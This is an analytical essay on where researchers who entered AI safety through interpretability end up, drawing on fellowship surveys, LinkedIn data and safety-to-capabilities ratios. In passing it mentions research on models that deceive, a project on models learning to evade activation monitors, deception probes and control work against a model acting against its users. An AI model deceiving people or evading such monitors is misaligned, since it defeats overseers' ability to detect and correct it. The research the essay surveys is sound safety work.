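# Career trajectories of researchers who entered AI safety through interpretability

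## Who counts as an interpretability entrant, and how many there were

AI safety is research that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Interpretability, one of its branches, explains what a neural network does by examining its internal workings, while most other safety research studies the network's outputs. In the early 2020s, interpretability was a common starting point for people who wanted to work on AI safety, and in at least one 2023 training course it was nearly the only one. Many of those newcomers are now several years into their careers. No published survey or database appears to track them as a separate group, so most of the evidence about them comes from figures on AI safety newcomers in general.

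### What the work consists of

A neural network is a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network performs well, but nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to recover those rules by reverse-engineering the network's computations.

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 a team led by Kevin Wang traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads respond when a name appears for the second time. Their signal makes later heads attend less to the repeated name, and the last heads in the chain copy the remaining name into the model's prediction. The team tested this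 account by switching heads off and measuring how the answer changed. Researchers call a set of components that work together in this way a circuit.

Explaining one word of a small model's output took a great deal of work, and the explanation leaves open why the model was choosing between the two names in the first place. Puzzles like this attract some people to the field. Critics of the field's popularity have argued that such puzzles attract people before they have a threat model (a specific account of how AI could cause serious harm) to judge their research against.

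### Fellowships, mentors and streams

Researchers commonly enter the field through a fellowship, a funded training programme of some weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor, an established researcher who assigns the project or helps to shape it. MATS is a large fellowship that has run since winter 2021-22 and, by its own count, has supported over 500 researchers. Each fellow joins a stream, which MATS describes as the mentor or mentors together with their other mentees. Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd report in *MATS mentor selection* that the median fellow in winter 2024-25 shared a mentor with two others. A stream normally pursues one agenda, a line of safety research with its own aims and methods.

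An interpretability entrant is a person whose first substantial AI safety work was in interpretability. A fellowship project of ten or twelve weeks clearly counts as substantial and a weekend hackathon does not, but many people fall in between. In winter 2023-24 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, took 30 trainees through a remote course of about a month that ended in a research sprint, then admitted 10 of them to the main fellowship. The other 20 had done real interpretability research, some of them probably for the first time, but no list of fellows includes them. Nanda planned a similar cut for winter 2026, from about 32 trainees to about 8.

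Not everyone in an interpretability stream is an entrant, either. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, but some earlier fellows had arrived with several papers in the field. Even those five may have worked on another part of AI safety first.

### Four outcomes and their borders

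Entrants' later careers fall into four categories. Some people stayed in interpretability and still do research that depends on examining the insides of models. Some changed agenda and now work on another part of AI safety, such as evaluations (measuring what models can do and tend to do), control (limiting the damage a model could cause even if it were working against its users), or governance. Others moved to capabilities work, which mainly aims to make AI systems more powerful or useful. Much of this work happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The rest left AI safety for work outside these areas.

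Fellowships often quote a retention rate, which is the share of a group still working in AI safety at a later date. It counts both people who stayed in interpretability and people who moved to other AI safety research, so it can be high even if many people left interpretability.

Sorting real people into these outcomes is harder than it looks. For example, a researcher might spend two years mapping circuits, then give it up and start training linear probes, which are simple detectors, to catch deception. To train one, the researcher collects examples of a model answering honestly and deceptively, and for each one records the model's activations, the list of numbers *h* that some layer produces. A standard statistical procedure then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w·h + b* high for the deceptive answers and low for the honest ones. The probe then flags any answer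 that scores above a chosen threshold.

There is a good case for coding this person as having stayed, because a probe needs access to the model's internals and interpretability researchers treat probes as part of their subject. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) accepted a paper on benchmarking deception probes, and MATS (2026) listed work on linear probes under interpretability in its winter posters. The case for "moved" is that the probe flags deception without explaining how the model comes to deceive, and flagging deception is the work of oversight and control. MATS (2025) classified a related project, on whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, under "Oversight & Control".

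A researcher who moved from mapping circuits to building detectors is most sensibly coded as having stayed in interpretability but left mechanistic interpretability. The best coding may still depend on the question. The researcher stayed if the question is whether people keep using their skills and tools, but probably did not if it is whether they still believe that understanding a network's computations is the way to make it safe. In a small dataset, this choice can affect the result more than anything else. For example, if 35 of 100 entrants still map circuits, 25 build detectors and 40 do something else, the share who stayed is 60% or 35%, depending on how the detector-builders are coded. Google DeepMind has made the boundary harder to draw by adopting what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing the safety problem first and using whatever method solves it, whether or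 not that method examines the model's internals.

A researcher's employer is also a poor guide to their research agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists an author at METR, which mainly evaluates what AI systems can do. Coding by employer would put that person under "changed agenda", although coding by publications would not. Classification is harder still at frontier labs, because they employ both safety and capabilities researchers and the same finding can serve both. For example, engineers have sped up language models with a technique very close to the logit lens, an interpretability method for reading a model's predictions at intermediate layers.

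Departures are also hard to date. In the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, 48% of fellows were studying for a degree. A fellow who goes back to finish a doctorate in another subject looks the same on a CV as one who has left AI safety. People who have left may also be the least inclined to answer a questionnaire from their old fellowship, which would bias the results.

### The intake in 2023

In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a course that teaches machine-learning engineering to people heading into AI safety, were in interpretability. The subject was also popular at Apart Research, which runs weekend research competitions. Its interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons, excluding one on governance. Organisers of the ML4Good bootcamps reported that students on three successive courses all began interested in interpretability.

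These numbers cover short courses and weekend events, whose participants can easily change their minds. MATS is a better source for entrants in the strict sense, since its fellows commit a season to a project. The share of its fellows working on interpretability has varied considerably.

| MATS cohort | What the count covers | Share in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only |
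| Winter 2023-24 | Symposium presentations | 52%, with mechanistic work in 37% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters, by category | 11 of 71 (15%) |
| Winter 2026 | Posters, by category | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams, without Nanda's | 8 of 34 (24%) |

The summer 2023 figure comes from the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, which reports that a third of projects were on evaluations and demonstrations, more than on mechanistic interpretability. So mechanistic interpretability did not dominate MATS, the larger programme, even in the months when ARENA's participants chose almost nothing else. By the following winter it had caught up with evaluations and demonstrations, and interpretability of all kinds took up the whole first day of a two-day symposium.

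### Why the share fell

Part of the drop from 52% to 15% comes from a change in counting, so the figures can't establish that newcomers lost interest. In winter 2023-24 a presentation counted if it featured interpretability at all, while the later posters each went into a single category. In the summer 2025 list, at least four projects outside the interpretability category worked with model internals. One probed how a model represents itself, and another steered behaviour by doing arithmetic on a model's weights. Including those four raises the count from 11 to 15 of 71, or 21%. Some projects should perhaps be removed, since the interpretability category also included one that used ordinary language-model prompting to find flaws in reward models. The winter 2026 category was even looser and included work on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

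The main explanation is that MATS changed what it offered. After the winter 2023-24 cohort, its staff concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and announced that they would shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control. They were cautious because the programme had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors could change the focus of the whole field. For winter 2024-25, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but there were only about 80 places. Filan and Kidd report that relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors were accepted. Because advisers rate mentors and mentors then pick fellows, a cohort's mix of projects reflects their preferences at least as much as those of the fellows.

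Application numbers are a cleaner measure of demand, and they are available for summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the process, reports that about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. A companion analysis, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, groups the empirical streams by subject. In the final round, 604 people applied to at least one interpretability stream, 627 to a control or oversight stream and 699 to a stream on dangerous capabilities. One stream is counted under both interpretability and control because its work spans them. Interpretability had fewer streams to apply to, and its count leaves out Nanda's stream, which runs its own selection and probably attracts many people who apply to no other interpretability stream. These figures suggest that interest had evened out across subjects rather than collapsed. The interpretability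 streams ranked only 41 of the 604 applicants, or 6.8%, a lower rate than in the other two subjects. Mathematical skill was the strongest predictor of being ranked in interpretability but did little to predict success in the other two.

Counting interpretability entrants from MATS's track labels is getting harder. MATS now places interpretability in an "empirical" track with control, evaluations and red-teaming, and defines that track by its methods instead of by agenda. It lists mechanistic interpretability theory in a different track, with the mathematics of agency and trust. The programme is also expanding to three fellowships a year, and MATS (2026) announced that its first autumn cohort will run from 28 September to 4 December 2026.

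MATS had supported about 500 researchers, and applying the lowest and highest shares in the table to that number gives an estimate of 75 to 260 interpretability entrants. The estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because it treats shares of posters and talks as shares of people and includes fellows who had previously worked on something else in AI safety. It also leaves out everyone who entered through a doctorate, a job or independent study.

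### What a first project says about a career

Critics cited the ARENA figure as a sign that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability. The person who had just run the course objected that the final projects were meant to give participants engineering practice and experience of working in a group, not to turn them into safety researchers or produce impressive results. By this account, the original plan did not require a safety topic, and participants drifted towards mechanistic interpretability because they had spent weeks around people doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to get a feel for research while improving their coding.

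The organiser's explanation is plausible, although organisers have some interest in defending their course and this one later joined Nanda's stream at MATS. When participants were asked how their views on AI safety had changed, some reported a higher opinion of mechanistic interpretability and others a lower one, while their opinion of technical safety research in general rose much more uniformly. Some had apparently finished the course thinking less of interpretability and more of the wider field, so counting all 14 projects as career choices would misclassify them.

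Fellowship projects are better evidence, but they have a similar problem. In the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, mentors most often shaped the fellow's project, and some assigned topics or handed out a list. A newcomer could therefore end up with an interpretability project mainly because they wanted to work with a particular researcher, or because they had only one offer. A fellow's next decision is stronger evidence, because by then they have tried the work and have other options. Of that cohort's 63 fellows across all agendas, 50 applied to continue their projects for several more months.

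## What fellowship alumni say in surveys

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports answers from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni. MATS did not separate the answers by stream, so they are only indirect evidence about interpretability entrants.

### What MATS alumni were doing in 2024

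Forty-nine percent of respondents said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which usually means living on a grant instead of a salary. Together, the two groups make up the headline figure of 78%. One respondent (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

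Not all of the remaining 15 or so people had left AI safety. One planned to continue working on AI policy in the US government, which is safety work by most definitions but probably falls outside the 78%. Another had a postdoctoral job on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Including policy work would probably raise the retention rate among respondents somewhat above 78%.

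"Working or interning" is also a loose category. Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. If that rate held for everyone who got past the first round, about 25 people had accepted jobs, yet about 35 said they were working or interning on alignment or control. The others must have started that work some other way, perhaps through a doctorate or by starting an organisation. One described co-founding a for-profit AI safety company.

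The survey also combined alumni who had finished at different times, from about two years earlier (the winter 2021-22 pilot) to less than a year earlier (summer 2023). MATS reported them together, so the 78% isn't a retention rate after any particular length of time.

Someone who moved from mapping circuits to evaluations would still tick "alignment/control", which is a more serious problem for tracking interpretability entrants. The nearest thing to evidence on how many stayed in interpretability is a remark by MATS, given without a number, that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni continuing with research.

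The career plans that MATS quotes show how varied these researchers' reasons were. One respondent wanted to find a way to split neural networks into meaningful parts, so that mechanistic interpretability could "get started properly". They expected strong interpretability to allow progress on the theory of agents, which would then allow progress on alignment. A second hoped to use interpretability to monitor a model's internal reasoning for signs of deception. A third was about to pause a doctorate and join an Anthropic team working on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The third plan would be a change of agenda if that respondent had started in interpretability, but MATS doesn't say where any of the three started.

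### The capabilities figure

MATS originally reported that 7% of surveyed alumni, or five people, worked on capabilities. It then found that two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the programme before winter 2023-24. Two others had first filled in the questionnaire in September 2024 and were not in the data used for the statistics. That left one person out of 72, or 1.4%.

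Including the two late respondents gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS also published this number but warned against using it, because it leaves out several other alumni who answered late. The objection is fair, since it makes no sense to accept late answers only from people who work on capabilities.

These percentages all depend on which box people ticked, and their job descriptions are more informative. One of the three named only the pretraining team at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage of training that gives a language model most of its general ability, so this is capabilities work on any reasonable definition. Another gave "alignment and pretraining" at the same company. The third was at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, working on start-ups meant to boost AI safety, and that is hard to see as capabilities work.

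People can also misclassify themselves in the other direction. When a reader asked about jobs at AI companies, MATS replied that alumni on safety teams there had generally ticked "alignment/control" and that some had also ticked "capabilities". A researcher whose safety work mostly made a product more useful could honestly tick only "alignment/control". Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two categories. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work", citing a training method that researchers had developed for safety but that also made chatbots commercially useful. If he is right, a survey can record what alumni are trying to do but is a poor measure of what their work contributes to.

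### What the missing answers could change

A response rate of 46% implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not answer. Their careers could change the result a good deal. Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents doing alignment research and *q* the unknown share among everyone else. The share among all alumni is then

*s = rp + (1 − r)q*

With *r* = 0.46 and *p* = 0.78, this comes to *s* = 0.36 + 0.54*q*.

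| Share of the 85 non-respondents in alignment research | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 27% | 50% |
| 39% (half the respondents' rate) | 57% |
| 78% (the same as respondents) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither end of the range is believable, but the middle is informative. Most alumni were in alignment research if just 23 of the 85 who didn't respond were doing it, which seems a safe assumption about people who had recently spent a season studying the subject. The claim that nearly four in five were doing it is much weaker, because it assumes that the people who ignored the survey resemble those who answered.

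The capabilities figure is even more sensitive to non-response. If one in ten of the non-respondents had gone into capabilities work, the overall share would be about 6%, compared with the published 1.4%. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough guide to people who never respond, and two of the three alumni who reported capabilities work answered late. Three people provide very weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that 1.4% is too low.

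A later figure from MATS offers a partial check. In 2024, MATS said it was using public information to find out where each of its alumni worked. In its 2025 call for applicants, it reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. It repeated both percentages for the same group in its call for autumn 2026.

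If the 80% came from this search and also held for the first four programmes, about 82% of the people who didn't answer the 2024 survey would have been working in AI safety, and response bias would have been small. But "AI safety or security" is a broader category than alignment research, so the two percentages could match even if non-respondents were less likely to do alignment research. The 80% also appears in advertisements for the programme, without an explanation of how MATS arrived at it. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that 80% of all 446 fellows to date had found permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants.

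### Five months after an extension

MATS also followed up a smaller group from the winter 2023-24 cohort, and interpretability was especially common in this group. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants for an extension that ran from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36.

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. Six (33%) described themselves as independent researchers and four (22%) were pursuing a PhD. One had co-founded Decode Research, a research organisation, and one was building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. Three (17%) had no paid position. MATS gives inconsistent figures for employees. It reports 6% at technical safety organisations in its summary but later says that about 17% had found work at "established orgs", possibly because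 the second count includes other kinds of employer.

Half of the group did not take part, so by the same calculation, the share of all 36 working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. MATS acknowledges the small sample and possible response bias, but adds that the results matched what its staff had heard informally from alumni.

These were also some of the programme's stronger fellows. To get into the extension, they needed an endorsement from their mentor, a research plan that satisfied outside reviewers and, in most cases, a grant they had won themselves. About three quarters of the extension group went on to publish their results in some form. Yet three of the 18 respondents had no paid work. MATS attributed this partly to there being too few safety jobs for the people who wanted them, and also mentioned weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill. Fellows who leave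 the field in these circumstances may be just as interested in interpretability as before.

The mismatch between fellows' plans and results supports this reading. Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows told MATS what they hoped to do next, and almost all gave joining an existing organisation as their first or second choice. Most were aiming for a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded, although several had tried. One respondent got a technical job at a frontier lab outside safety, but MATS doesn't say whether this person had wanted a safety job and settled for something else. A survey that asked only about current jobs would not distinguish people who settled for capabilities work from those who chose it after losing faith in safety research.

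Hiring has changed since MATS collected these answers in December 2024. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation, was doubling. He also said that hiring managers had the money to recruit but struggled to find people who met their standards. The 2024 group's low success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how later fellows fared.

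### Independent research as a waiting room

About three in ten respondents to the 2024 alumni survey were independent researchers, as were a third of those in the extension follow-up. Both reports count them as having stayed in AI safety. That was true when MATS surveyed them, but many seem to have been doing independent research while they waited for a job.

Fellows in the MATS extension generally lived on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which run out unless the funder renews them. MATS reports that most of those considering independent research worried about its stability, and that several people were still doing it while they looked for permanent jobs. Some fellows wondered whether doing MATS a second time was their best realistic option.

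Alumni of the earlier programmes had similar complaints. One told MATS that after years of applying for AI safety jobs, they had tried working on short-term grants and found it too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and credited the contacts they made at MATS with keeping them committed. When MATS asked alumni what would help them, 46% said introductions to research collaborators and 39% said job recommendations.

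Still, some people choose independent research. One respondent had about ten projects in mind and planned to work through them alone, starting with the quickest. Independent work can also grow into an organisation. Surveyed alumni reported founding several, including Timaeus, which they built around a research agenda they had been developing. Kidd considers independent research on a grant a perfectly good outcome, and it may be better than a job for someone who wants to pursue an unfashionable idea in interpretability.

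The overall figure depends heavily on how independent researchers are classified. If half of the 21 or so in the 2024 survey later left the field, the share of respondents in alignment research would fall from 78% to about 63%. If none of them counted as settled, it would be 49%. MATS could find out how many stayed by surveying the same people again a year or two later, but it doesn't appear to have published a second round.

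The longer fellowships get, the more retention measured one year after the start reflects the length of the fellowship. The 2024 extension lasted four months. By January 2026, according to Kidd, about 75% of fellows were going on to a six-month extension, and some were staying for twelve. A fellow who started in summer 2025 could still have been on the programme in summer 2026.

### Figures from other programmes

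ARENA, an engineering course where interpretability projects dominated in June 2023, surveys every participant on the last day. ARENA reports that 24 of the 29 people who finished the course in February 2026 were applying for full-time jobs in technical AI safety or planning to, and four more were already in recruitment processes. The remaining participant had no such plans but was already working part-time on alignment.

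The next course ended in June 2026, and six of its 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety. All six had received their offers before the course began, so the jobs can't be attributed to ARENA. Six others were in hiring processes, eight were applying and five intended to apply later. The last participant was heading for work that combines AI safety and biosecurity. These answers are hopeful, and participants gave them at the end of an intense and enjoyable month. The figures from MATS's extension show that such hopes can be far from what people are doing five months later.

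ARENA's June survey gives some evidence of participants' tastes. The course spends a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations. Nine of the 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part, and only one chose evaluations. But the most common requests for future courses were for more coding with AI agents, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), oversight and control. One participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability now that the industry's priorities had shifted. It seems that newcomers in 2026 could enjoy the puzzles of interpretability more than anything else on the course without planning a career in it. However, the sample is small, and eight of the 26 came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so many were not new to the field.

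SPAR, a large research training programme, has no comparable survey. However, its parent organisation, Kairos (2026), reports in *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* that it found around 80 former participants who had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched online and staff checked each case by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it probably is, since the search would miss people with little public presence. But the 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, and it doesn't say how many people took part in total, so the success rate could be high or very low. SPAR alone expected to accept more than 500 participants in its latest round.

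Kairos also says that many people have recently moved from research into what it calls generalist work, such as running programmes and starting new projects. It now considers a shortage of generalists a bigger problem for the field than a shortage of researchers. Someone who leaves interpretability to run a fellowship is still working in AI safety, but a survey that offered only research jobs as answers would make them appear to have left the field.

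The remaining programmes offer even less evidence. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week research programme in London, cites a 90% figure for its alumni in a recruitment message, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026), but it doesn't seem to have published a survey to support it. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams under a mentor, commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's two directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp and that its organisers could comment on the report before publication, though they describe Holton's investigation as independent. MATS and ARENA have the same conflict of interest when they assess themselves.

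Pivotal, another fellowship, also appears to have published no alumni survey. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses public records on 67 Pivotal alumni, 10 of whom later did another fellowship. This is a further sign that finishing one programme often doesn't lead straight to a job.

### What outcomes by stream would look like

No fellowship appears to have published its alumni's outcomes by stream. A table of these outcomes would need a row for each agenda in which people started, with mechanistic interpretability separate from other interpretability work. It would need columns for people who were still in interpretability, had moved to other safety work, had gone into capabilities work or had left. It would also need separate columns for independent researchers on grants and for people nobody could trace. The rows for other agendas matter as much as those for interpretability, because learning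 that a third of interpretability entrants had left would mean little without the same figure for people who started in, for example, evaluations.

The table would also have to compare fellows at set times after their fellowships, such as one year and three years, and exclude anyone who had previously worked on another part of AI safety. MATS probably has most of this information, because it knows each fellow's stream and has been tracing where its alumni work. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database that holds information about programme participants with their consent. Kairos hopes fellowships will use the database to track what their programmes achieve, which could make it possible to compare several of them.

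Even complete survey data for one cohort would cover very few interpretability researchers. MATS had 60 fellows in summer 2023, and about a fifth of their projects were in mechanistic interpretability, which suggests around 12 people. At the response rate of the 2024 survey, five or six of them would have answered, and one person changing jobs would shift the result by almost 20 percentage points. Reliable figures would require combining several cohorts or searching public records instead of relying on alumni to reply.

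## What public career records show

Many fellows list their fellowship and later jobs on LinkedIn, so a researcher can trace them without a survey. Someone who has lost interest in AI safety and would ignore a survey from their old programme may still keep their profile up to date. But a search for the fellowship's name misses anyone who never listed it. The researcher must also judge from a job title and employer whether each person works on safety, whereas survey respondents decide this for themselves.

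### Clay's 647 profiles

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships and judged that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that another 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs but not explicitly on safety teams. After their fellowship, 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship.

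| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

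The 80% is a rough figure, and Clay presents it as one. Clay worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and decided by eye who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. Two readers were surprised that the share was so high. Clay answered that MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni. This is weak support, because MATS hasn't explained how it defined safety work either. The dataset also includes people who were still on a fellowship. If, say, they made up 15% of the profiles and Clay counted them all as working in AI safety, the rate among people who had finished would be about 76%.

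For interpretability entrants, the bigger problem is that the data includes many people from other fields. GovAI, Talos and IAPS prepare people for work on AI governance, and Tarbell trains journalists. Together they account for about a third of the profiles, and some of the other programmes take governance fellows too. MATS accounts for another third. If between 15% and 52% of its fellows worked on interpretability, as in the cohorts with published figures, the dataset contains roughly 33 to 113 of them, or 5% to 17% of the total. Outcomes in a group that small could differ greatly from the average without anyone noticing. If 65 of the 647 had started in interpretability and all of them had left AI safety, a retention rate of 89% among everybody else would still produce 80% overall.

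Clay's table helps show who counts as an entrant. About 15% of the MATS fellows had already done another fellowship, so their MATS project may not have been their first substantial safety work. The true share is probably higher, since Clay notes that people are much less likely to list junior or less competitive programmes on LinkedIn. The largest overlaps were with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven).

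Clay found it inefficient that one in ten fellows went on to another fellowship. One reader thought it seemed fine, because a fellowship pays for a career change and some people need six months rather than three. Someone on a second fellowship looks like a success in a retention figure, but may be in the same position as the independent researchers waiting for a permanent job.

### Who is missing from the profiles

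Clay's 218 MATS profiles, found by searching LinkedIn, cover just under half of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by early 2026. MATS's 2024 survey reached almost the same share of alumni, though the two methods probably missed different people.

It is hard to tell whether this makes the 80% too high or too low. People who left for unrelated careers have little reason to mention a three-month research programme, which would make the figure too high. Some people who stayed, such as those in sensitive government jobs, may have no public profile, which would make it too low. People who moved to capabilities work are perhaps the least likely to leave out the fellowship, because it is a good credential. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 30 of the 123 respondents said the programme had strengthened their CV.

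Starting from a full list of participants would solve part of the problem. Claremont McKenna College's *Outcomes* describes how the college matched over 6,000 public LinkedIn profiles with its own student records to confirm that they belonged to graduates. A fellowship that did the same would know which participants it hadn't found and could look for them on lab websites, in author lists or through their old mentors. An outsider like Clay can't do this without the fellowships' help.

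### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

MATS does have a full list, and a figure that seems to come from it appeared in a 2026 forum thread about *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS. One commenter wrote that, based on MATS's longitudinal career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. The commenter was probably Ryan Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, because the comment refers to "our alumni" and appears to revise an estimate from *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023).

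MATS doesn't appear to have published the data behind the ratio, and the data may not be in good order. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to clean and verify the career information it collects automatically and to consolidate its older records. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be".

The 2025 survey can't fill the gap. In an analysis of the answers on employers, the share of respondents at AI safety organisations ranges from 83% to 100% across cohorts in the table, but the summary gives a range starting at 50%. The survey was also voluntary, and *MATS fellow selection* recommends treating the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

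Even so, 8 to 1 is far lower than the ratio in the 2024 survey, in which about 35 respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control and one worked on capabilities.

| Evidence | Safety to capabilities | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 35 to 1 | Jobs and internships, as respondents described them |
| The same, with two late replies | 12 to 1 | As above |
| The same as the first row, with independent researchers | 56 to 1 | Adds people doing alignment research without an employer |
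| Clay's profiles | 18 to 1 | Any safety work against non-safety jobs at frontier labs |
| Forum comment, 2026 | 8 to 1 | Jobs, with no published definition |

Response bias could explain the whole difference between 35 to 1 and 8 to 1. About 85 alumni didn't answer the 2024 survey. If they had alignment jobs at the same rate as the respondents, only about nine of them would need to be working on capabilities to bring the ratio for all alumni down to 8 to 1. That is about one in ten, which is easy to believe.

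Time may also explain part of the difference. The 35 to 1 ratio leaves out independent researchers, who would have needed jobs when their grants ended, and not all of them would have found one in safety. People in the field had noticed this route into capabilities work by 2023. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), an essay by an organiser of university AI safety groups, one reader said they knew people who couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs and went into capabilities. Another had heard MATS participants joke that they would have to do the same. But for time to explain the whole difference, capabilities jobs would have had to grow quickly, from 3% to 11% of the combined total in about two years.

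The definitions also differ. Survey respondents chose their own labels, whereas someone classifying a frontier-lab job from a public profile might count it as capabilities work unless the profile named a safety team.

The 8 to 1 ratio is probably the better guide to where MATS alumni work now, because it is more recent than the other ratio and should cover people who don't answer surveys. It is also unflattering to MATS, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone chose it to make the programme look good. If the safety side of the ratio is the 80% of alumni that MATS advertises, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, or roughly 45 of 446.

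Clay's ratio of 18 to 1 may describe the same situation, although it looks more favourable. Governance fellows and journalists seldom have the technical background to build AI models, so most of the 30 or so people in non-safety jobs at frontier labs probably came from the technical programmes. If 80% of the 218 MATS profiles were in safety and 22 of those 30 people were from MATS, the ratio for MATS alone would be about 8 to 1. Someone could check this with the raw data, which Clay offers to share with people who have a good reason to use it. They would also need to look beyond the frontier labs, because Clay's 4.5% leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies and in universities.

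### How many capabilities researchers would cancel the benefit

A fellowship that sends some of its alumni into capabilities work could still make AI safer overall if its safety researchers do more good than those alumni do harm. Kidd wrote the 2023 post partly to answer critics who said that training programmes were producing people who sped up AI. In it, MATS estimated that one additional safety researcher from its programme was worth 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers. It reasoned that most capabilities researchers worked on things irrelevant to the danger, such as image generation, and that safety research had more easy problems left to solve.

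Call this exchange rate *v*. If a programme sends *S* people into safety and *C* into capabilities, it does more good than harm when

*vS > C*

Among 90 alumni who split 8 to 1, 80 would work on safety and 10 on capabilities. If each safety researcher offsets five median capabilities researchers (*v* = 5), the 80 offset 400, which is 40 times as many as the programme produced. The programme would break even only at *v* = 1/8, when one capabilities researcher undoes the work of eight safety researchers.

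Others have suggested even more forgiving rates. The university organiser guessed in 2023 that more than 10 new capabilities researchers for each new safety researcher might still be acceptable, because AI was already attracting so much attention that a few more people would matter little. The comment with the 8 to 1 figure puts the break-even point at about 1 safety researcher to 100 in capabilities, and says 1 to 10 "isn't crazy". Taken literally, this makes Kidd's original standard much easier to meet. Some readers may have reversed the ratio and understood it as requiring 10 to 100 safety researchers per capabilities researcher, a standard MATS would fail at 8 to 1. The literal reading fits better with the 2023 estimate, in which one safety researcher also outweighs several in capabilities.

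A simpler version of the argument needs no exchange rate. If the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers across the field is what matters, a programme helps whenever its own ratio is higher than the field's. Another commenter in the 2026 thread illustrated this with invented numbers. If a field has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that adds 500 to each lowers the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher from 10 to 7, even though half its alumni work on capabilities. Adding 80 safety researchers and 10 capabilities researchers instead would lower it to about 9.3.

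A programme with an 8 to 1 record would improve the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers even if there were 4,000 in safety and 10,000 in capabilities. That safety figure is the top of Kidd's range of 2,000 to 4,000, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety.

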